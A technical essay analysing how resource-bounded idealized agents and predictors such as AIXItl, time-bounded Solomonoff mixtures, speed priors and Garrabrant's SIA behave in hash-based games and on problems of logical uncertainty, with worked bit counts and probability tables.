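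If a candidate were proved valid, each of its larger claims would therefore be evidence that a string is a hash. A short, fast candidate that could make such claims for ordinary hashes could recognise them without their preimages. Hutter's variant in which a candidate checks its claim during each cycle does not help either, because the check would also need to establish that the string is a hash.

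### Whether the hash matters

A commenter on the post objected that AIXItl should handle the game well, because the relation between $h_n$ and $s_n$ has nothing to do with the relation between the button and the reward. The commenter argued that if AIXItl failed here, it would also fail if both strings were random noise. A game in which the agent needs the hash relation to earn the reward might be harder.

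The author replied by imagining that a reliable test showed $h_n$ was not a hash. A player who learned this would know that the game had changed and might reasonably stop trusting the old strategy. The author argued that AIXItl treats the lack of a proof that $h_n$ is a hash like a reliable indication that it is not. The requirement that claims be valid on every history supports this, because a candidate without a preimage must make the same claim whether or not $h_n$ is a hash.

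The bit counts also show that the comparison with noise fails. Suppose the environment shows a random 512-bit string and later an unrelated random 256-bit string, and 1 is always rewarded. The shortest suitable program copies out 768 bits for each complete round and 512 bits for the current string. A candidate can prove that this program fits without knowing anything about the current string, and the program does not treat round $n$ as an exception. Reversing the reward in round $n$ then adds $K(n)+d$ bits, as it does for AIXI, so AIXItl's confidence grows.

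The noise program also fits the hash game, since it can copy out any strings. AIXItl relies on it in the first few rounds, when including the code for SHA-512 would add more bits than it saves. If that code takes 5,000 bits and saves 512 per complete round, it makes up for its length after ten rounds. From about the eleventh round, the best provable programs use SHA-512 for the earlier rounds and treat the current string as an exception. This better description of the strings would make AIXItl less sure about the reward. With $K(n)$ at 5 bits and $d$ at 10, its odds for button 1 would drop from about 33,000:1 to 1,024:1.

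The commenter is right that a sensible player would keep the two matters separate. AIXItl can consider an environment program that does this, where exceptional strings may occur but 1 always pays. But it has no evidence favouring this program over one in which an exceptional string comes with a reversed payment, because the two programs differ only in exceptional rounds and the history contains none.

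The agent could learn if there were exceptions, rounds in which $s$ did not hash to $h$ and 1 paid anyway. A program that reversed the payment for all exceptional strings would no longer fit. After $m$ exceptions, a program could still reverse the payment for the next one, but it would have to specify that the change begins with exception number $m+1$. This would take about $K(m+1)$ bits on top of $d$, so the agent's confidence would grow with the number of exceptions it had seen.

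### Dependence on the programming language

When $d$ is 10 bits, AIXItl presses 1 in every round and earns every dollar. The argument so far shows only that its confidence stops growing. For AIXItl to press 0, the programs that reverse the payment must have more weight than those that preserve it, which depends on the language the programs are written in. The post says only that AIXItl "may" consistently prefer 0.

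A language could have an instruction for exceptional rounds that reverses the payment by default and needs ten more bits to leave it unchanged. Then $d$ would be $-10$, and the highest provable claim for button 0 would be 1,024 times that for button 1. AIXItl would press 0, receive nothing, see the preimage, and press 0 again in the next round. It could lose nearly a million dollars in a million rounds. With the same language, AIXI would soon press 1, because it can establish that $h_n$ is a hash, and reversing the payment in a round with a normal string still requires specifying $n$.

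AIXItl can also lose in an ordinary language if the stakes are uneven. Suppose the largest reward the environment can give is \$5,000, and a program needs 11 bits to specify that 0 pays this amount in the exceptional round. Those bits reduce the program's weight by a factor of 2,048, but the reward is 5,000 times as large, so the claim for button 0 is about 2.4 times the claim for button 1. AIXItl would press 0 in every round and never receive the \$5,000. AIXI would also consider this reward, but its odds against a change near round 1,000 would be about $2^{26}$ to one, far too high for the reward to affect its choice.

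The dogmatic prior in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* can also stop AIXI itself from learning, but in a different way. While AIXI follows the favoured policy, the environment that would punish a deviation makes the same predictions as the rest of the prior, so its share of the weight never changes. AIXI never deviates, so it never finds out that it would not be punished. In the hash game, an AIXItl that keeps pressing 0 tests its suspicion in every round and finds it false, but then forms the same suspicion about the next round.

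So a remedy for one problem may not help with the other. The paper describes how additional exploration can overcome a dogmatic prior, since an agent that deviates discovers what actually happens. In the hash game, pressing 1 reveals that 1 pays in the current round, which AIXItl would have found out anyway, and is no evidence against an exception in the next. Making the agent short-sighted doesn't help in the hash game either. An agent that cares only about the next reward ignores threats about the distant future, and the paper notes that AIXI then succeeds at predicting sequences, but the suspicion in the hash game is about the dollar at stake in the current round.

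The languages that cause trouble need not be very strange. The machine behind the dogmatic prior needs about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits to run programs written for an ordinary machine, where $\varepsilon$ is the level of expected reward below which AIXI stops obeying. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, that is about 10 bits. The hash game likewise requires only that an instruction for exceptions have a bad default. Another construction in the paper, the indifference prior, makes all actions equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime, but it requires a machine on which every program's length in bits exceeds the agent's lifetime in cycles.

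In pure prediction, a poor choice of language does only temporary harm. Neth describes a "gruesome" universal machine on which zeros followed by ones are simpler than zeros forever. A predictor that uses this machine may at first expect the wrong continuation, but different versions of Solomonoff's prior come to agree as the data accumulate. Defenders of the theory often cite this convergence as a reason not to worry about the choice of machine. They answer the complaint that the prior is incomputable by pointing to computable approximations. Neth argues that the two replies conflict, because computable approximations do not always converge to the same predictions. The hash game suggests a similar conflict for agents, since two versions of AIXItl with different languages could keep pressing different buttons throughout a game in which the corresponding versions of AIXI would come to agree.

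### Candidates that contain the preimage

The argument so far assumes that no candidate can find $s_n$. This assumption fails if a 256-bit preimage fits into a candidate. The post does not discuss this possibility.

For any 256-bit string $s$, there is a candidate with $s$ written into its code. In each round it checks that the latest complete round followed the rule, then computes the hash of $s$ and compares it with $h_n$. If they match, the candidate claims $2^{-(c+256n)}$; otherwise it claims zero. It always presses 1. The time limit $t$ only needs to allow a few runs of SHA-512 and some bookkeeping in each cycle.

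The candidate never claims too high a value. When $s$ matches, the environment program that contains $s_1,\dots,s_{n-1}$ and $s$ reproduces the history and pays a dollar for pressing 1, so the value of pressing 1 is at least $2^{-(c+256n)}$. When $s$ does not match, the candidate claims zero, which cannot be too high. The same proof works for every $s$, with only the string changed, so AIXItl accepts all $2^{256}$ of these candidates if its limit on proof length is large enough for one of them.

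One of the accepted candidates contains $s_n$. A candidate that presses 0 cannot validly claim as high a value, because the programs that reward 0 have too little weight. In the example, the heaviest of these programs is lighter by a factor of $2^{25}$ near round 1,000. AIXItl therefore follows a candidate that presses 1, and its confidence has grown with experience, as AIXI's does.

In the next round $h_{n+1}$ has a different preimage, so that candidate will normally claim zero. But another candidate contains $s_{n+1}$, and AIXItl can follow a different candidate in each cycle. AIXItl can handle RSA keys that change every cycle in the same way if each prime fits into some candidate, even though no single candidate could factor all the keys in time.

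Together, the candidates try every possible input, although no single candidate inverts SHA-512. AIXItl does this exhaustive search in every round as part of its usual computation of about $2^l\cdot t$ steps per cycle.

$l$ doesn't have to be unusually large either. To use an environment program that computes SHA-512, a candidate needs the code for SHA-512, which takes 5,000 bits in the earlier example. Adding a preimage takes only 256 more. If $l$ is too small for the code, the candidates have to treat the strings as noise, so AIXItl learns to press 1. If $l$ is large enough for both the code and the preimage, AIXItl learns because one candidate can verify $h_n$. AIXItl can fail to learn only if $l$ lies between these two sizes, a range of roughly 256 bits.

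A generous time limit narrows the range. A candidate that can compute $2^{40}$ hashes per cycle needs to store only 216 bits of the preimage, since it can try every value of the other 40. AIXItl therefore fails at the game as stated in the post only for a narrow set of limits, and only if the language or the stakes favour button 0.

A version with longer preimages could cause trouble over a much wider range. Using longer inputs with SHA-512 would change the problem, because once the inputs are much longer than 512 bits, practically every 512-bit string should be the hash of some input. The game instead needs a function that quickly turns an $L$-bit string into a $2L$-bit string, and whose outputs are very rare among strings of that length and infeasible to recognise. Treating the current string as an exception then takes $L+K(n)+e$ additional bits, but the difference between the two buttons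 is still $d$.

If each of $2^l$ candidates can try at most $t$ inputs per round, together they can try at most $2^l\cdot t$ of the $2^L$ possible preimages. With $L$ set to $l+\log_2 t+20$, some candidate would find the right preimage in fewer than one round in a million. This does not prove that AIXItl could not verify the string, since a proof might use some property of the function without finding the preimage. Ruling that out would require a further assumption about the function.

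The environment's designer also has to choose $L$ after learning the agent's limits. For any AIXItl there may be a version of the game whose strings it cannot verify, but an AIXItl with a larger $l$ could verify them and learn that version.

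## Time-bounded predictors that use no proofs

AIXItl can have trouble in the hash game because it can use only what it can prove about the current string. A time-bounded mixture needs no proofs. It learns which button gives more reward, although it never determines whether the current string is a hash.

### The mixture and its cost

A predictor is a program $\rho$ that assigns a probability to every possible sequence of percepts, given the agent's actions. Hutter averages all predictors that have at most $l$ bits and answer within $t$ steps:

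$$\xi^{t,l}(x_{1:n})=\sum_{\rho\,:\,\ell(\rho)\le l,\;t(\rho)\le t}2^{-\ell(\rho)}\rho(x_{1:n})$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ stands for the first $n$ percepts, and the notation leaves out the actions. As $l$ and $t$ grow, the mixture approaches the universal prior.

If the true environment $\mu$ is one of the predictors, the mixture gives every history at least $2^{-\ell(\mu)}$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it. Solomonoff's error bound depends on the same property, so it also holds for the mixture, with $\ell(\mu)$ in place of $K(\mu)$. Hutter expects the true environment to be among the predictors in many problems, including classification and the prediction of sequences with an easily computed rule. He is less confident about games against a skilled opponent and the chemistry of biomolecules, where the environment may be hard to compute.

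The agent searches exhaustively through possible futures, so with $A$ actions, $B$ possible percepts and a plan of $j$ cycles, each decision takes on the order of $(AB)^j\cdot 2^l\cdot t$ steps. That is $2^l$ times as many as the same search would take if the agent already knew the environment. Hutter objects that such a search produces poor chess. He also objects that the predictors cannot reuse work from earlier cycles, and he doubts that any practically interesting AI system operates like that.

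The search matters little in the hash game because the player only needs to look one payment ahead, but the factor $2^l$ and the repeated work remain.

### The hash game without proofs

In *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, each round's history lists the string $h_n$, the button, the payment and the preimage $s_n$, in that order. A predictor must therefore assign $h_n$ a probability before receiving $s_n$. A fast predictor cannot determine whether $h_n$ has a preimage, so in every round it can do no better than treat the string as 512 coin tosses.

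One predictor treats all the strings as coin tosses and predicts a dollar whenever the player presses 1. In each round it gives $h_n$ a probability of $2^{-512}$, the payment a probability of 1, and $s_n$ a probability of $2^{-256}$. A second predictor makes the same predictions, except that in round $n$ it predicts that button 0 pays. Specifying $n$ and reversing the payment takes $K(n)+d$ additional bits. The two predict equally well until the payment in round $n$, so the odds against the second predictor at that point are $2^{K(n)+d}$ to one, the same as for AIXI.

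AIXItl has to treat the current string as an exception because its best description of a string shrinks from 512 bits to 256 once the preimage appears. A predictor cannot make the same revision, because it would have to assign $h_n$ a probability of $2^{-512}$ and later assign "$h_n$ followed by $s_n$" a probability of $2^{-256}$, and two events together are never more probable than one of them alone. AIXItl can because it uses proved lower bounds on a probability, which can rise when a certificate arrives.

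This derivation is not a proved theorem. It assumes that the limits leave room for the simple predictor, including enough time to read the history, and that no predictor within the limits does much better than chance on the strings. Without the second assumption, a rival that is wrong about the payment could make up for it by predicting the strings better. SHA-512 must therefore be more than hard to invert. A function that appended 256 zeros to a scrambled 256-bit string could be just as hard to invert, but a predictor would soon learn to expect the zeros.

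The third assumption is that $l$ is too small for a predictor to store many preimages. A predictor that contains the code for SHA-512 and the preimages for some rounds can predict the strings of those rounds with certainty. Each stored preimage takes 256 bits and saves 768, a net saving of 512, so it takes ten to offset the 5,000 bits of code. Such predictors can therefore dominate only if $l$ is at least about 7,600 bits.

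A larger $l$ would probably do no lasting harm. At some point a predictor has no room for another preimage, and the current string may then be the first for which it lacks one. The odds for button 1 could fall to $2^d$ to one in that round, as they do for AIXItl. But from the next round on, the history contains an exception for which pressing button 1 was rewarded, so confidence grows again.

### Sampling and evaluating

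The distribution of SHA-512 hashes of 256 coin tosses is easy to sample from but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to evaluate. Drawing a sample takes one run of SHA-512, but computing the probability of a given string requires determining whether any sequence of 256 tosses hashes to it.

A predictor that computes the probability of each next bit can also generate samples, by tossing a coin with that bias for each bit. The converse fails if one-way functions exist, because some distributions can then be sampled quickly even though no algorithm can quickly compute their next-bit probabilities. A one-way function can be computed quickly, but given its output on a random input of length $n$, any fast algorithm's chance of finding a preimage falls faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$. An algorithm counts as fast if its running time grows at most as a polynomial in $n$. Nobody has proved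 that one-way functions exist, though most of cryptography depends on them.

Cryptographers can use a one-way function to construct a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random input, the seed, into a longer string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Sampling from the generator's output distribution is easy by definition, but no fast program can evaluate that distribution. Such a program would return a probability of zero for most random strings and a positive number for every output of the generator, so it would be a fast test that distinguishes the two.

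Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, calculate how much such strings cost a predictor with limited time. They consider programs $P$ that can both sample and evaluate within a time limit, and choose the one that minimises

$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log_2 1/P(X)\bigr]$$

where $|P|$ is the program's length in bits and $X$ is the data. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that a bounded observer can learn. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the number of bits that remain unpredictable. Suppose a generator turns $k$ random bits into $n$ bits, and no fast test can tell its outputs from coin tosses with an advantage greater than $\varepsilon$. Then the time-bounded entropy is at least $n-2-n\varepsilon$, and the epiplexity is at most a constant plus $n\varepsilon$.

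If SHA-512 is such a generator for 256-bit inputs, and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, a fast predictor needs at least about 510 bits on average for each hash, while a predictor with unlimited time needs 256. The low epiplexity means a fast observer can learn almost nothing from the hashes except that they look random.

The result also depends on the order in which a predictor sees the strings. If the preimage came first, the predictor would give it a probability of $2^{-256}$ and then predict the hash with certainty, so the pair would also have a probability of $2^{-256}$. In the game, the hash comes first, and a fast predictor gives the pair a probability of about $2^{-768}$. Bayes' theorem requires the two probabilities to be equal, but they differ by a factor of about $2^{512}$.

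Finzi and colleagues prove a general version for one-way permutations, which are one-way functions that pair each $n$-bit string with exactly one $n$-bit string. Predicting the output first takes more bits in total than predicting the input first, and the gap grows faster than any fixed multiple of $\log n$. A fast model that predicts well from input to output must therefore violate Bayes' theorem for at least some inputs. The time-bounded mixture avoids an explicit contradiction because it predicts percepts only in the order they arrive.

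### When the payment depends on the hash

The order of prediction can also change how an agent acts. The forum post *A problem with resource bounded Solomonoff induction and unpredictable environments* describes a betting game. In round $i$ the player sees a string of $i$ bits, chooses an action, sees another string of $i$ bits, and is then paid. The later string is always random. In nine rounds out of ten the earlier string is the hash of the later one, and in the tenth it is random too. Action 0 always pays 0.5. Action 1 pays 1 if the earlier string is the hash of the later one and nothing otherwise, so it earns 0.9 on average.

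The agent in the post uses a mixture of predictors whose running time grows at most as the square of the length of the history. The best of them learn the payment rule and apply it correctly once they have both strings. But to evaluate action 1 before the later string arrives, the agent must average over all the strings that might follow. No fast predictor can produce the matching string, so the predictors spread their probability over all $2^i$ strings. In round 256, the agent expects action 1 to earn about one part in $10^{77}$, so it chooses action 0.

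The agent sometimes acts at random to learn, but this does not correct the mistake. When it takes action 1 this way, it gets the reward about nine times out of ten. Each time it does, the predictors had already predicted the reward, because they had just observed that the strings matched. Their error is about the later string, and they repeat it in the next round.

Sampling is hard here because no fast program can generate a later string that matches the earlier one, although anyone given the earlier string can check a proposed match. A commenter on the post attributes the failure partly to this difference between generating and checking. Another points out that an agent would learn the figure of 0.9 if it predicted the payment before the later string.

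The original hash game avoids the problem because the payment comes before the preimage and does not depend on it. A predictor with the rule "1 pays if $s_n$ hashes to $h_n$" would also fit that history, but it must include code for SHA-512 and predicts the strings no better. If that code takes 5,000 bits, the predictor's weight is smaller by a factor of about $2^{5000}$.

### Universal extrapolation and one-way functions

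Hutter's mixture contains only predictors whose probabilities can be computed within the time limit. It excludes the true rule of the hash game, which is easy to sample from but hard to evaluate. A broader mixture would include every distribution that a fast program can sample from. Let $Q^t(x)$ be the probability that a universal machine outputs $x$ when it receives random bits as its program and runs for $t$ steps. If a randomised program of $s$ bits generates the data and $t$ is large enough to simulate it, then $Q^t$ gives every sequence at least about $2^{-s}$ times its true probability. Over $m$ rounds, the average excess log loss is at most about $s/m$ bits per round, which tends to zero as $m$ grows.

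Universal extrapolation means sampling the next string from $Q^t$, given the strings so far. The difficulty is doing it quickly. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, trace the idea to Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin, who suggested in 1990 that universal inductive inference is feasible if and only if one-way functions do not exist. They gave no exact statement or proof of this, but they did state, also without proof, that one-way functions do not exist if and only if a fast algorithm can approximate $Q^t(x)$ for typical $x$ from any distribution that is easy to sample.

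Hirahara and Nanashima proved an average-case version in 2023. In their setting, a short program randomly generates an environment, which then generates the sequence. A fast predictor can succeed on most such sequences if and only if one-way functions do not exist. But this predictor may still take exponential time in some environments.

Their 2025 paper requires the predictor to succeed in every environment. The environment is an unknown randomised program of $s$ bits that generates $m$ strings of $n$ bits each in at most $t$ steps. The predictor knows $s$, $n$ and $t$, and outputs a guess before each string. It counts as accurate in a round if the probability of any event under the distribution of its guesses differs by at most $\varepsilon$ from the probability under the true distribution. It has to be accurate with probability at least $1-\delta$ over a random round and a random history.

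The theorem depends on the unproved assumption that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm, given $x$ and $t$, can with high probability output a number between $K(x)$ and $K^t(x)+O(\log|x|)$. Here $K^t(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t$ steps. The assumption would hold if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were easy on average.

Under this assumption, Hirahara and Nanashima construct a predictor that runs in time polynomial in $t$ and needs about $s\,n^2/(\varepsilon^6\delta^5)$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. If the predictor knows $m$ in advance, a different construction needs on the order of $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ rounds but takes time $t^{O(1/\delta)}$. Even a predictor with unlimited time needs on the order of $s/\varepsilon^2+s/\delta$ rounds.

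The assumption is incompatible with one-way functions, and so is any theorem of this kind. To see why, suppose a program alternates between printing a function's output on a random input and printing the input itself. Take $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.25$. Half the rounds show inputs, so the predictor must be accurate in at least half of these. If each output has only one preimage, being accurate means naming it with probability at least 0.9, so the predictor inverts the function at least 45% of the time. An attacker could insert any output into such a history and read the preimage from the prediction. If one-way functions exist, then for every efficient predictor there is some short, fast program whose data it fails to predict in this sense.

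This failure need not affect the agent's rewards. In the hash game, the mixture cannot predict $s_n$, but it doesn't need to. A predictor can also be accurate in most rounds and still be wrong about rewards, if rewards are a small share of what it has to predict.

A weaker aim is to predict as well as any other efficient predictor, and Hirahara and Nanashima achieve this without unproved assumptions. They construct a family of polynomial-time algorithms such that if some polynomial-time algorithm can predict the bits of a sequence to any constant accuracy, one in the family can too. The method cuts the history into short blocks and samples random programs that may read all the completed blocks. It keeps a program only if its output begins with the bits already seen in the current block, then uses the program's next bit as the prediction.

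When ten bits of the block are already present, this takes roughly $2^{10}$ attempts, times a constant. A program in AIXI's prior must reproduce the whole history, including every random bit, but here a program only has to continue the history. The constant may still make the method too slow to use in practice.

This theorem does not cover a version of the hash game in which the strings grow longer and the function remains one-way. In each round of the original game, about 256 bits of $h_n$ determine the rest of $h_n$ and all of $s_n$. About two thirds of the bits in the history therefore follow from earlier ones, but no efficient algorithm can predict them, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the payment.

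### Speed priors

Hutter's mixture gives no weight to a predictor that takes more than $t$ steps. A speed prior instead reduces a program's weight gradually as its running time grows. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original version in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* in 2000, starting from the postulate that the total probability of all strings that take longer than $t$ to compute should be inversely proportional to $t$.

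His definition uses a procedure called FAST, which runs all programs in phases. In phase $i$, a program of $\ell$ bits receives $2^{i-\ell}$ steps, so each phase takes about twice as long as the one before. A 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps and a 15-bit program that needs 20 steps both finish in phase 20, when they receive 1,024 and 32 steps respectively. The speed prior weights phase $i$ by $2^{-i}$ and each program that prints the string within that phase by $2^{-\ell}$.

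In *The New AI* (2003), Schmidhuber describes the speed prior as based on the fastest way of describing an object instead of the shortest. He reports that predictions based on it lose little compared with optimal predictions when the prior dominates the distribution that the data come from, meaning that it gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the distribution gives it. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) extended the guarantees to other data. They also introduced a variant, $S_{Kt}$, and call Schmidhuber's prior $S_{\text{Fast}}$. In the table, $\tau$ is the time that a program of $\ell$ bits takes to print the string.

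| | $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | $S_{Kt}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a program | about $2^{-2\ell}/\tau$ | $2^{-\ell}/\tau$ |
| Data with a proved guarantee | deterministic sequences computable in polynomial time | the same, and random sequences whose probabilities a polynomial-time program can estimate to within a constant factor |
| Time to compute the prior | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Time on a sequence computable in polynomial time | polynomial | exponential |

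For the 10-bit and 15-bit programs, the universal prior favours the shorter one by a factor of 32. $S_{Kt}$ favours the faster one by a factor of about 1.6. $S_{\text{Fast}}$ counts length twice, so it favours the shorter one by a factor of about 20.

The guarantee for $S_{Kt}$ compares it with a predictor that knows the true distribution. Let each prediction incur a loss between 0 and 1, and let $L$ be the expected total loss of the informed predictor over $n$ predictions. The additional loss of $S_{Kt}$ is at most

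$$2D_n+2\sqrt{L\,D_n},\qquad D_n=O(\log n)$$

If $D_n$ is 25 and the informed predictor loses 10,000, $S_{Kt}$ loses at most 1,050 more than the informed predictor. On a deterministic sequence the informed predictor loses nothing, so $S_{Kt}$ makes at most a logarithmic number of errors. Filan and colleagues leave open whether $S_{\text{Fast}}$ also predicts random sequences well. They prove that neither prior is computable in polynomial time.

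$S_{\text{Fast}}$ runs in polynomial time on easily computed sequences, but the constant factor can be too large for practical use. FAST reaches a program of $\ell$ bits only after about $2^\ell\cdot\tau$ steps. For a fixed sequence, $2^\ell$ is a constant, so the running time is still polynomial in the length of the sequence. But if a pseudorandom generator produces the sequence from a 256-bit seed, the constant is at least about $2^{256}$.

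The guarantee for $S_{Kt}$ does not cover the hash game, because an estimate to within a constant factor would be enough to tell hashes from other strings. We can still work out from the formula how $S_{Kt}$ would behave. A program that contains the preimages prints the history quickly. Even a running time of ten million steps would reduce its weight by only about 23 bits, while using the preimages saves 512 bits per round. After about ten rounds such programs dominate. $S_{Kt}$ would then predict $s_n$ as soon as $h_n$ appeared, as AIXI does, but computing that prediction by running the programs would mean trying up to $2^{256}$ preimages.

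Speed priors penalise the time needed to produce a string from a program, not the time needed to find the program. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) uses two related measures. Computational depth is the least work needed to produce an output from a description close to the shortest possible. Work-bounded complexity is the length of the shortest description that produces the output within a given work budget.

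The two measures distinguish hashes from other hard cases. If every short program for some output runs for $10^{100}$ steps, the output is deep, and producing it in a realistic number of steps may require a much longer description. A hash is shallow because a short description, consisting of its preimage and the code for SHA-512, produces it almost at once. Its work-bounded complexity is therefore low even when few steps are allowed. A predictor given only the hash still needs about 510 bits or more to encode it, because no fast method is known for finding the short description.

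## When a predictor's earlier guesses become its evidence

In the games described so far, a predictor learns each percept right after predicting it. Fast predictors can also be applied directly to logical uncertainty by having them predict the bits that a slow program has yet to print. The true bits then arrive long after the predictions, and in the meantime a predictor may base later guesses on its own earlier ones.

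Scott Garrabrant, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, tried this method in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (2015), a series of forum posts. A single question is a poor test of such a predictor, because any program that searches through all proofs will eventually answer every question that has a proof. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* therefore makes the questions harder as the predictor gets more time, and examines where its probabilities settle. In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016), for example, question $n$ is whether the $10^n$th decimal digit of $\pi$ is a 7. A predictor that lacks the time to compute the digit should settle at a probability of about one tenth.

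### Sampling programs that fit

Garrabrant called his algorithm SIA, for "Solomonoff induction inspired approach". Ordinary Solomonoff induction would find the slow program itself, which is no help to a predictor that has to answer quickly. SIA therefore limits the running time of the programs it considers. It receives the slow program $E$, a time limit $T(N)$ for its own prediction of bit $N$, and a smaller limit $R(N)$ for the programs it samples. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* gives the procedure in code, which amounts to four steps:

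1. Start at $N=1$ with a random program $M$ and a random whole number $g$.
2. Let $n$ be the number of bits $E$ has printed so far. If $4^n\cdot R(N)\cdot\log R(N)\cdot N<T(N)$, run $E$ for one more step.
3. If $E$ prints a new bit in that step, keep drawing new pairs of $M$ and $g$ until a program reproduces every bit that $E$ has printed. The program may take up to $g\cdot R(i)$ steps to reach bit $i$.
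4. Output $M$'s bit for position $N$, add one to $N$ and return to step 2.

Each additional bit of code makes a program one-eighth as likely to be sampled, and each value of $g$ is half as likely as the one before it. The sampled programs may toss coins. The probability that SIA outputs a 1 is its degree of belief that bit $N$ is 1.

Step 3 has the effect of a Bayesian update, because a program's chance of surviving is proportional to its chance of getting all the known bits right. SIA runs each program only once, so a program guesses the bit at position $N$ in the same run as all earlier bits and can remember its earlier guesses.

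Garrabrant had a reason to expect good results. Suppose some questions behave like tosses of a biased coin, and a surviving program answers them with the wrong probability. A modified program can use the right probability on those questions without changing its other answers. It is more likely to get those questions right, and its advantage grows without limit as more of them arrive, so it should eventually make up for its additional code.

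### An algorithm that trusts its own guess

The counterexample uses a function $f$ whose values are single bits. Computing $f(n)$ takes $2^n$ steps, and for large $n$ no faster method predicts it better than a coin that lands on 1 with probability one third. The slow program prints

$$E(2k)=f(2k),\qquad E(2k+1)=f(2k+1)\ \text{XOR}\ f(10^k)$$

where the XOR of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Sampled programs get $R(N)=N^2$ steps, multiplied by $g$. (Garrabrant sets $T(N)=N^3$, but with that limit step 2 would never run $E$ after the first position. A slightly larger one, such as $N^4$, avoids the problem.)

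Take $k=6$. Bit 13 is then the XOR of $f(13)$ and $f(1{,}000{,}000)$, and bit 1,000,000 is $f(1{,}000{,}000)$ itself. At position 13 a program with $g=1$ has 169 steps, while $f(13)$ takes 8,192. It can compute neither of the two values, so it should treat both as tosses of the one-third coin. Exactly one of them is 1 with probability

$$\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac49$$

and the best it can do is guess 1 with that probability.

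At position 1,000,000 the program has $10^{12}$ steps. It can now compute $f(13)$ easily, but $f(1{,}000{,}000)$ would take $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ steps. The value of $f(13)$ gives no information about $f(1{,}000{,}000)$, so the right probability is still one third.

However, the program has already guessed bit 13. If $f(13)=0$, bit 13 equals bit 1,000,000, so both guesses can be right only if they match. If $f(13)=1$, both can be right only if they differ. A program can therefore copy its old guess when $f(13)=0$ and reverse it when $f(13)=1$. Its answer at position 1,000,000 is then 1 with probability 4/9 in the first case and 5/9 in the second.

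SIA favours the programs that do this. The table compares a copying program with one that tosses a fresh one-third coin at position 1,000,000. The last two columns give each program's chance of getting both bits right.

| $f(13)$ | $f(1{,}000{,}000)$ | Fresh coin | Copy or reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10/27 | 15/27 |
| 0 | 1 | 4/27 | 12/27 |
| 1 | 0 | 8/27 | 12/27 |
| 1 | 1 | 5/27 | 15/27 |

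Copying improves the chance by a factor of 3 when $f(1{,}000{,}000)$ is 1 and by a factor of 1.5 when it is 0. Similar gains occur at every power of ten, with a geometric mean of about 1.9. If the copying program needs 100 more bits of code, it starts out less likely by a factor of $2^{300}$, but the gains offset this after about 330 powers of ten. From then on, SIA's probability at the powers of ten keeps switching between 4/9 and 5/9 instead of settling at 1/3. At the other even positions, the probability can still approach 1/3.

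The copying program is right about bit 1,000,000 about 51% of the time on average, compared with 56% for the fresh coin. But SIA discards every program that gets bit 13 wrong, and whenever a run of the copying program gets bit 13 right, it also gets bit 1,000,000 right. The argument for expecting SIA to work is therefore flawed, because improving a program's answers to one group of questions does not help it survive if the change breaks a useful link with its other answers.

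The copying rule would be correct if the program had seen the true bit 13, because that bit and $f(13)$ together determine $f(1{,}000{,}000)$. But the program has only its own guess, made by tossing a coin, and it treats that guess as an observation. A bettor who adopted SIA's probabilities would pay 44 or 56 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if $f(1{,}000{,}000)$ is 1, although such tickets are worth 33 cents on average.

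The programs cannot correct the mistake in time because the true bits take so long to compute. Bit 13 takes as long to compute as bit 1,000,000, because it depends on the same value of $f$. Even bit 5 depends on $f(100)$, which takes $2^{100}$ steps if the formula holds for a number that small. SIA runs $E$ for at most one step per prediction, so it would make more than $10^{30}$ predictions before it could check its fifth prediction.

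In an earlier version of the example, SIA also had to answer the question corresponding to $f(13)$ on its own. A commenter on *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* pointed out that programs could then store the answer in their code, where it could help with many later questions, and might no longer guess 4/9 for the combined question. Garrabrant removed the separate question, which is why the odd values of $f$ never appear alone in $E$. He acknowledged that he had no formal proof that SIA fails on the full set of mathematical sentences, but he suspected a general impossibility result for any method that scores programs by how many answers they get right and samples them by score and simplicity.

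### Two attempted repairs

In August 2015, after conversations with Benja Fallenstein of MIRI, Garrabrant proposed a repair called iterated resource-bounded Solomonoff induction, which remakes all the earlier guesses for every new question. To predict bit $n$, it runs $E$ for $n$ steps and collects the bits $E$ prints. It then samples programs until one correctly predicts each of these bits from the true bits before it, and uses that program to guess bit 1. Another program that passes a similar test guesses bit 2 from the guess for bit 1, and so on up to bit $n$. Each guess gets the same $2^n$ steps, so no guess has to agree with one made in less time.

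Suppose the new guess for bit 13 comes from a program that has had time to compute $f(13)$ but not $f(1{,}000{,}000)$. This requires an $f$ that takes longer to compute than the original, since $2^n$ steps are enough to compute the original $f(n)$. If $f(13)=0$, the program should guess 1 for bit 13 with probability one third, and copying the guess gives the right probability, one third, that bit 1,000,000 is 1. If $f(13)=1$, the program should guess 1 with probability two thirds, and reversing the guess also gives one third.

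The repair should work this way if the sampled programs use their time well, but Garrabrant had no proof that they would. He had no positive results about the algorithm, and only suspected that it would handle simple cases like this one.

*Fixing Resource Bounded Solomonoff Induction (draft)* describes a different repair, which tests the programs on very few bits. The test positions are so far apart that a program predicting the bit at one of them has time to compute the true answers at all the earlier ones. Positions 13 and 1,000,000 are too close together to both be tested, so a program would gain nothing by making its two answers agree. The draft selects the positions partly at random so that no fast program can anticipate them. Otherwise, programs could answer well at those positions and badly everywhere else. The draft's author later marked a step in the proof as wrong.

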